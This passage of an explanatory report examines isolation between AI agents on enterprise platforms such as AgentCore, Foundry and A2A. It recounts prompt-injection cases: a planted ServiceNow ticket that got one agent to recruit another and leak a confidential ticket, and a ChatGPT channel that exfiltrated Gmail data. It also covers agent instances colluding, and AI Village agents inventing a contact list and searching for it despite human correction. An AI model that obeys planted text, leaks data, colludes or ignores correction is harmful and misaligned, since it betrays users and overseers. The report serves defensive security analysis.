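The boundary between users depends most on the customer. AWS says that AgentCore does not enforce which user belongs to which session. Suppose a bank's website confuses two clients and sends Bob's question with Alice's session ID. AgentCore will route the question to Alice's virtual machine, where the agent can read the files from her session, even though her machine is still isolated from Bob's.

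Foundry avoids this mistake by default because it identifies the user from the sign-in. But a bank's clients usually sign in to the bank, not to Microsoft, so the bank's application can supply a label for each client, which Microsoft calls an isolation key. Microsoft warns that the key only sorts sessions and does not authorise anyone, and that Foundry does not check whether the application sent the right key.

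*Foundry hosted agent isolation with Microsoft Agent Framework* (Barreto, 2026) explains that Foundry has independent settings for the user, which determines whose data the agent may use, and the sandbox, which determines where its code and files are located. An application can therefore put several users' conversations in one sandbox, but the customer's own code would presumably have to keep each user's files separate.

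Stored memory works in a similar way. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a user, Theo, tells an agent that his favourite colour is vermilion. The agent remembers this in Theo's next conversation, but when another user, Casey, asks about a favourite colour, the memory search finds nothing, although both users' memories are in one database. Microsoft lets the developer choose the key that divides the memories, so a whole team could also share one memory.

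Foundry also separates regions, storing each agent's data in the region where the agent has its address. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* recommends giving each region its own deployment, with its own identity, network and quota. A company's agents in Germany and Japan may then run identical code without sharing any files.

### One request from sign-in to shutdown

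Suppose Maria, a claims handler at an insurance company, asks the company's assistant on Foundry which of her open claims still need an engineer's report. She has signed in through Microsoft's identity service, Entra, which has issued an access token (a signed digital pass that identifies her). The insurer's application sends the pass to Foundry with her question.

Foundry reads Maria's identity from the pass. This is her first question, so Foundry creates a session and starts the orchestrator, the lead agent. In the pattern Microsoft recommends, the orchestrator checks whether the question is one the assistant is meant to handle and then delegates it to a specialist. Here the specialist is a claims agent with its own identity and address.

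The claims agent now needs the insurer's records but has no password for them. According to Microsoft, Foundry exchanges Maria's pass for one that carries the agent's identity and the permissions she has delegated to it. The new pass works with only one named service, so a pass for file storage does not work for a database. The service that holds the records checks the pass and the permissions before it releases anything. If the claims agent followed an instruction in a malicious document to fetch the chief executive's medical claim, the request would fail unless Maria could open that claim herself.

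An agent can also run without a user, for instance to sort new claims overnight. Foundry then proves to Entra that it is allowed to act for this type of agent, gets a pass for the particular agent, and exchanges it for one that works with the service the agent needs. The agent's own permissions determine what it can read. If the claims agent answered Maria in this mode, it might read claims that she isn't allowed to see and repeat them to her.

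The orchestrator therefore has to pass Maria's identity to the specialist along with her question. Salesforce, which sells a product for this purpose, warns that one request may pass through many agents and even several organisations. It says companies without a plan for passing along the user's identity have to choose between security and functionality.

The claims agent returns a list, and the orchestrator writes the reply. After 15 minutes without another request, Foundry shuts down the virtual machine and saves its files. If Maria comes back the next day and the application supplies the same session ID, a new machine starts with those files. Foundry stores the conversation history separately, so the session ID alone does not bring back her earlier messages.

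AgentCore also stops an idle machine after 15 minutes by default, and stops even a busy one after eight hours. It then erases the machine's memory, along with any files the customer hasn't set up storage for. A later request with the same ID gets a fresh machine. Foundry keeps files through a period of inactivity by default, but AgentCore does not.

Separate identities also limit the damage an attacker can do by taking over an agent. Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks* advises customers never to let agents share an identity, so that a compromised agent can reach only what its own role allows. In Foundry, Microsoft gives every hosted agent its own identity at deployment, but contrary to this advice, older agents and some still in development share one identity across a project. When a customer's agent kept appearing under different identities, an answer on Microsoft's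 Learn website recommended that the customer's access check accept both the agent's identity and the project's. That would probably fix the error, but it would also admit anything else acting under the project's identity.

### How agents of different companies deal with each other

Businesses also want their agents to work with other companies' agents, which requires a controlled exception to this isolation. Foundry and AgentCore both support Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for this. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). The specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools.

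Suppose the insurer's claims agent wants a repair estimate from a chain of garages. It first downloads the garage agent's card, a small file at a fixed address on the garage's website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills with example requests, the address for sending it work, and how to sign in. Anyone can usually read the card, but only callers who sign in can send work. An agent can also find cards in a registry.

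The claims agent then sends a message that describes the damage. The garage's agent can answer a simple question directly, but for longer work it creates a task with its own ID. The task's state starts as "submitted" and then changes to "working". If the garage's agent needs a photograph, it changes the state to "input required", and the claims agent sends the picture with the same task ID. The task ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". A completed task normally comes with an artifact, A2A's word for the output, which here is the estimate.

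The insurer's agent can check the task's status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the garage's agent a web address to notify. The last method is risky because a malicious caller could supply an address inside the garage's network and trick the garage's agent into contacting a private system. The protocol therefore advises agents to refuse private network addresses.

The claims agent never learns which model the garage's agent uses, what is in its memory, which tools it called or how it planned the work. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* calls such agents "opaque" because they do not share memory, tools or direct access to resources. This is close to Drexler's recommendation to give each component only the information its task requires.

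But the protocol does not require agents to keep their internals secret. A message can contain any text or file, so a careless or misled claims agent could tell the garage the highest price the insurer would pay. The garage also writes the card's description of its own agent, and signing in proves the caller's identity but does not show that the caller is honest.

A2A gives agents at different companies a channel, a way to find one another, and a standard way to hand over work. The first two are among the six conditions for acting together. The companies still set the goals, and the insurer wants a low price while the garage wants a high one. But the agents of two rival garages could both gain from higher prices, like the sellers in Anthropic's market experiment.

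### Evidence of what customers want

The most explicit statements that businesses want isolation come from software vendors. Octopus Deploy's *Sandboxing AI Agents* reports that securing agents is a top concern for large enterprises, based on many discussions with them. Almost any enterprise would say this, so it reveals little about how much convenience they would give up for security. Microsoft's account of its early customers is more specific, but it says they adopted hosted agents mainly because the service ran and scaled the agents for them. It lists separate identities as one feature among several.

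Octopus Deploy also disputes that every agent needs a sandbox. It agrees that agents on a programmer's own computer need one, since they can run commands and read almost any file. But it argues that agents shared among a company's staff usually have a narrow task, and that the company can secure their tools like any other web service. This argument is reasonable for agents that only call a few fixed tools, but less convincing for the agents that Foundry and AgentCore host, many of which write files and run code.

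*Designing Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Liu, Rotta and colleagues, 2025), written for Microsoft, gives a regulatory reason for splitting agents up. It describes companies that began with a single agent for everything. Such an agent has access to financial, medical and personal data at once, which makes it hard to comply with rules that limit each use of data to what it needs. Separate agents for each field can each have less access. Yet the paper also says that the breakthrough comes when many agents "share context, divide labor, and merge results", so the customers it describes apparently want their data kept separate but the agents' results combined.

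Companies' actions are somewhat better evidence than vendors' reports. In June, InfoQ (2026) described a crowded market for agent sandboxes and noted that E2B, which specialises in them, had gained many customers among the largest American firms. But customers may buy a sandbox just to run untrusted code safely, without caring whether agents can contact each other.

A clearer case is Abnormal AI, an email security company whose agents completed about 77,800 investigations a day in October 2026. If an email reaches many people, the company saves work by investigating it once. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* says that a new request joins an investigation already in progress only if both belong to the same customer. If one suspicious email reached two customers at once, the agents would apparently investigate it twice, so Abnormal AI evidently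 considers the separation worth some duplicated work.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the customer is responsible if an agent sends data to another company's model, server or agent, including any transfer out of the customer's chosen region. A bank that has promised its clients to keep their data in Europe therefore has to check every outside agent it connects, even if it uses Foundry's regional storage.

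There is more survey data on the adoption of agents than on isolation. TechTarget's *Plan a multi-agent orchestration framework for scalable AI* cites a McKinsey report from November 2025, in which 23 per cent of organisations were scaling up agents somewhere in the business and 39 per cent were only experimenting. Many buyers must therefore be setting requirements for large groups of agents before they have run such a group. Asking security chiefs in a survey to choose between stricter isolation and faster or cheaper work would be much more informative than asking whether they worry about security.

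### Pressure to connect agents

Customers sometimes write publicly about isolation because it gets in their way. On Microsoft's Learn website, one customer described trying to connect an unattended hosted agent to a tool through a connection that required a person to consent to every call. This worked for staff who used the agent through Foundry's website, but the unattended agent received a link to a consent page instead of an access token, and nobody was there to click it. This single case does not show how common the problem is, especially since people mostly write to such sites when something has gone wrong.

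TechTarget's *Orchestration is becoming enterprise AI's real test* describes a broader version of the complaint. Many companies have bought agents from several vendors, or received them as part of other software, and now want to link them and remove duplicates. The article suggests that buyers may find it harder to make these agents work together than to choose any one of them. This claim rests on the journalist's reading of the market, but it is consistent with the support for A2A.

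AWS already sells customers a way to remove the isolation between agents. AWS's *Instances* describes an option in which several agents run on one rented machine and share its files. "Instances" here refers to the machines, not to running copies of a model. If two agents use the same infrastructure settings and the customer calls both with the same session ID, AWS's AgentCore puts them on the same machine. The session can last 14 days, compared with a limit of eight hours on AgentCore's usual virtual machines.

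InfoQ (2026) reports an example in which specialised agents share a folder of code, tests, documentation and security files, and can call each other as tools until the job is finished. AWS encourages customers to combine isolated and shared virtual machines, with an orchestrator on an isolated machine sending long jobs to workers on a shared one.

Each agent on the shared machine keeps its own credentials, so an agent that writes documentation does not automatically gain the permissions of one that releases software. But the agents can still influence each other through the shared folder. For example, the documentation agent can leave a file there that the release agent reads and acts on.

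### Effects on a group of instances

Tenant isolation does the most to stop a large collective from forming. Suppose 100 customers each run 50 instances of one model. If all 5,000 instances could message each other, they could form about 12.5 million pairs. With isolation between customers, each group of 50 can form only 1,225 pairs, for a total of 122,500, or about 1 per cent as many. Under the argument from numbers, 100 separate groups of 50 are therefore much less worrying than one group of 5,000.

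This protection depends on how well the other routes out of the sandbox are closed. A2A opens one by design, and any public website that accepts text can be another, as the German wiki was for OpenAI's agents. InfoQ reports that Microsoft's sandbox infrastructure can block calls to any site not on an approved list, whatever the software inside the sandbox allows. This limit is firm because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. However, in October 2026 Microsoft still listed controls on outgoing traffic among the preview features it does not recommend for production.

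Tenant isolation also does nothing about shared blind spots, so copies at two rival banks may still overlook the same kind of fraud.

Isolation between users and sessions matters on a smaller scale. It stops an instance working for Maria from leaving a note for one working for her colleague. A customer may have good reasons to remove this isolation, and can easily do so by dividing memories by team instead of by user, or by putting several users in one sandbox.

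Permission boundaries and separate credentials leave the instances free to communicate but limit the damage they can do. This works best against a single faulty agent, because agents that talk to each other can combine their permissions. If only one of two agents may read salaries and only the other may send email, together they can leak the salaries without either exceeding its permissions. A security team that reviews each agent separately could easily miss this.

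None of these measures stops the instances on one customer's team from talking to each other, because the customer is paying for them to work together. Anthropic's separately run grader is a rare product that partly isolates two instances on the same job. Most of the other barriers protect data from outsiders or unauthorized staff, and a team of agents could cooperate towards the wrong goal without crossing any of them.

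Within a team of agents, customers mainly get ways to monitor the agents and intervene. Most agents hosted on Foundry send a record of their activity to a monitoring service by default. An administrator can also revoke permissions for all agents of one type at once, which would stop a misbehaving group faster than finding and disabling each agent individually. Someone must first notice the misbehavior, which OpenAI was slow to do.

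## Two failures of isolation in business software: Asana and ServiceNow

Asana sells software that companies use to plan projects and assign tasks. On 1 May 2025 it released a server for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, so that an AI assistant could look up information in a customer's Asana account, such as which tasks were overdue. But the server had a bug that could show one organisation's data to users at another.

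Asana discovered the bug on 4 June and took its MCP server offline. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed their information to other users of the server. There was no outside attack. Lyons reports in The Register that the server was down from 5 to 17 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, but only those an MCP user had permission to see.

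TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the platform leaked data for a month. That may overstate what Asana disclosed, which was only that data could have leaked. The exposure can have lasted at most 34 days, because the server had been available for only that long before the discovery.

Asana's incident report does not explain the coding error, but a later case shows how such a leak can happen. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in the official MCP library for the TypeScript programming language. If a server reused one connection object for several clients, a reply meant for one client could go to another. For example, if two companies asked for their overdue tasks at the same time, the server might fetch both lists with the right permissions but send one company's list to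 the other. Giving each customer's agents their own virtual machine would not prevent this, because the error occurs in a service that all the customers share.

The Asana bug was a poor channel for collusion. Nothing in Asana's account suggests that an agent could choose whose data it received or reply.

### ServiceNow's agents could recruit each other

Large companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other internal records, and ServiceNow's Now Assist product adds AI agents that work on these records. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni reported that someone with very limited access could misuse these agents by planting text in a ticket.

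AppOmni tested two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Aaron Costello, who led the research, set up a user account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to submit a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it followed those instructions and got the second agent to copy a confidential ticket into the test user's own ticket, where that user could read it.

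ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user administrator rights or emailed data out of the company. These were all AppOmni's own tests, not attacks on real customers.

Three default settings let the agents find each other:

- Both of the language models that customers could choose for these agents supported agent discovery.
- When a customer published several agents to the same channel, such as the main chat assistant, ServiceNow automatically put them in one team.
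- ServiceNow marked each newly published agent as discoverable.

If an agent could not finish a task alone, a background component searched its team for another that could help. According to AppOmni, most administrators did not realise this component existed. Many customers may therefore have had agents that could find and communicate with one another without having decided to set this up.

The permission checks did not stop the attack because, by default, the agents act with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation. This works well when that person is an ordinary employee, but gives much less protection when they are an administrator, who can open almost everything. The identity attached to a request is that of the person who started the job, even if someone else wrote the instructions the agent is following.

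A single agent that could both read tickets and change any record would have been just as easy to misuse. Agent discovery mattered because it let a planted instruction combine the abilities of separate agents.

### A bug to fix and a feature to keep

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that ServiceNow had updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks, but that the feature was still on by default. Costello, who wants it off unless a customer turns it on, told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because the behaviour was expected and not a bug.

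ServiceNow responded very differently to another of AppOmni's findings. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) describes a flaw that let an outsider impersonate any ServiceNow user using only an email address and then create an AI agent with high privileges. ServiceNow patched it, and there were no known attacks.

The difference makes commercial sense. No customer wants strangers to impersonate its staff or another company to receive its task list, so a vendor loses little by fixing such faults. But ServiceNow's customers pay partly for agents that can use each other's skills. If something goes wrong, the vendor can point to settings that the customer could have changed.

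The Asana case is only weak evidence that customers will notice a leak to another company and punish the vendor for it. Asana found the bug itself, and there is little public evidence that customers left. But Asana shut down the whole service for almost two weeks, which suggests that it expected customers to care.

AppOmni recommends two main protections for ServiceNow customers. One is to split the agents into teams that each handle a single task, though an attacker could still use planted text to misuse whatever the agents on one team can do. The other is to have a person approve each use of a tool that can change records or send email.

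Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem, and acknowledged that it would undercut the automation. Even human approval probably wouldn't be a reliable fix, because a tired administrator could easily approve a harmful request from one ServiceNow agent to another, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

### A channel between ChatGPT accounts

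A 2026 case combined a leak between customers with planted instructions. The security company Check Point found that ChatGPT ran code for different accounts in separate containers, but the containers all fetched software packages from one internal Artifactory service. OpenAI's test agents had used the same kind of service for their message boards.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that one account's container could attach text to an item in the service, and another account's container could read it. An attacker could leave instructions there, but also had to get the victim's ChatGPT to look for them, for example through a shared conversation. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT followed the instructions, retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it for the attacker, while answering the victim's question as usual.

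This leak is better documented than Asana's, because Check Point wrote text from one account and read it from another. But this was a demonstration, and no actual theft is known. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the channel was already gone when Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the service. It is harder to stop agents from following planted text, and OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

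### Authentication and its limits

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Two entries are about groups of agents. In Microsoft's summary, "insecure inter-agent communication" means an attacker can forge, intercept or alter messages because agents do not properly check who sent them or whether anyone has changed them. "Cascading failures" are single faults that spread across agents and tools until they affect the whole system. SC Media notes that OWASP lists spread from one tenant to another as a sign of a cascading failure.

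The security company Aikido lists remedies for insecure communication, such as signed messages, connections on which both sides prove their identity, and discovery that admits only authenticated agents. These would help against a stranger posing as a company's agent, but they would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, in which the first agent was genuine and the problem was what it had read. The OpenAI agents' digital signatures had a similar limit.

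Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist in their announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that the risks are not theoretical. They name a real incident for six of the ten entries, but not for either of these two.

However, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned, describes a good example of a cascading failure with no attacker. It happened in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly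 told them it did not exist.

Authentication would have made no difference here either, because every agent was what it claimed to be. Running the agents on different companies' models didn't help. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have distinguished Claude's empty file from a real list.

They also recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other a form with fixed fields instead of free text. If ServiceNow's first agent had been able to pass on only a ticket number and a category, the planted request could not have reached the second agent. Structured handoffs make agents less flexible, though, because they can no longer ask each other for help that nobody anticipated.

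Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time, even with explicit instructions to protect it. To guard against such leaks between users, they recommend a separate context window for each user and task. A stronger protection is to give the agent placeholders instead of the real data. An ordinary program then checks permissions and fills in the values, so the protection does not depend on how the model behaves.

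### What governments advise

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It describes the "confused deputy" problem, where someone with few privileges gets a trusted agent to do something they could not do directly. Essentially the same thing happened in the ServiceNow tests.

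The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to all others. Agents should have only the permissions they need, and customers should separate high-risk agents from the rest. When one agent delegates a task to another, the delegation should expire, and a record should show who granted what. The agencies also want logs of all exchanges between agents. These measures would make an attack like AppOmni's easier to investigate, and separating high-risk agents might prevent it.

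The agencies also suggest that several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, with a human joining them for high stakes. This recommendation looks weaker, because in Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, pairs of agents regularly approved each other's work without the required evidence. Agents may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time.

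The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use them for riskier or more sensitive work, such as drafting legal documents and processing insurance claims.

The US standards agency, NIST, has made less progress. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt its general security controls to AI. As of 20 October 2026, multi-agent systems were one of five proposed topics, but NIST had released only an outline for another, predictive AI.

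### Less communication or better access rules?

Buyers seem to have wanted better access rules and monitoring more than they wanted less communication between their agents. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites August 2025 research by Okta in which 78 per cent of security leaders named the access and permissions of "non-human identities", such as agents, as their main security concern. Okta sells identity management software, so it has an interest in this result. The research came after the Asana leak but before AppOmni published its findings, so it cannot show how buyers reacted to the ServiceNow weakness.

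The products on sale suggest the same preference. On 19 November 2025, AppOmni (2025) announced a tool for ServiceNow customers that blocks prompt injection and data leaks and quarantines malicious users, while the agents keep working together. Official advice is similar, even for contact with strangers' agents. Australia's National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* tells businesses to assume that such agents might attack or manipulate theirs and to limit what their own agent can access, but does not tell them to avoid contact.

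This evidence is rather indirect, because vendors decide what to sell and which settings to turn on. The number of ServiceNow customers who turned off agent discovery or split up their teams after the company's email would be more informative, though some customers may have left the setting alone because they never looked at it. If ServiceNow made discovery opt-in, as Costello suggests, the number of customers who turned it on would be a much better measure of how many want their agents to recruit each other.
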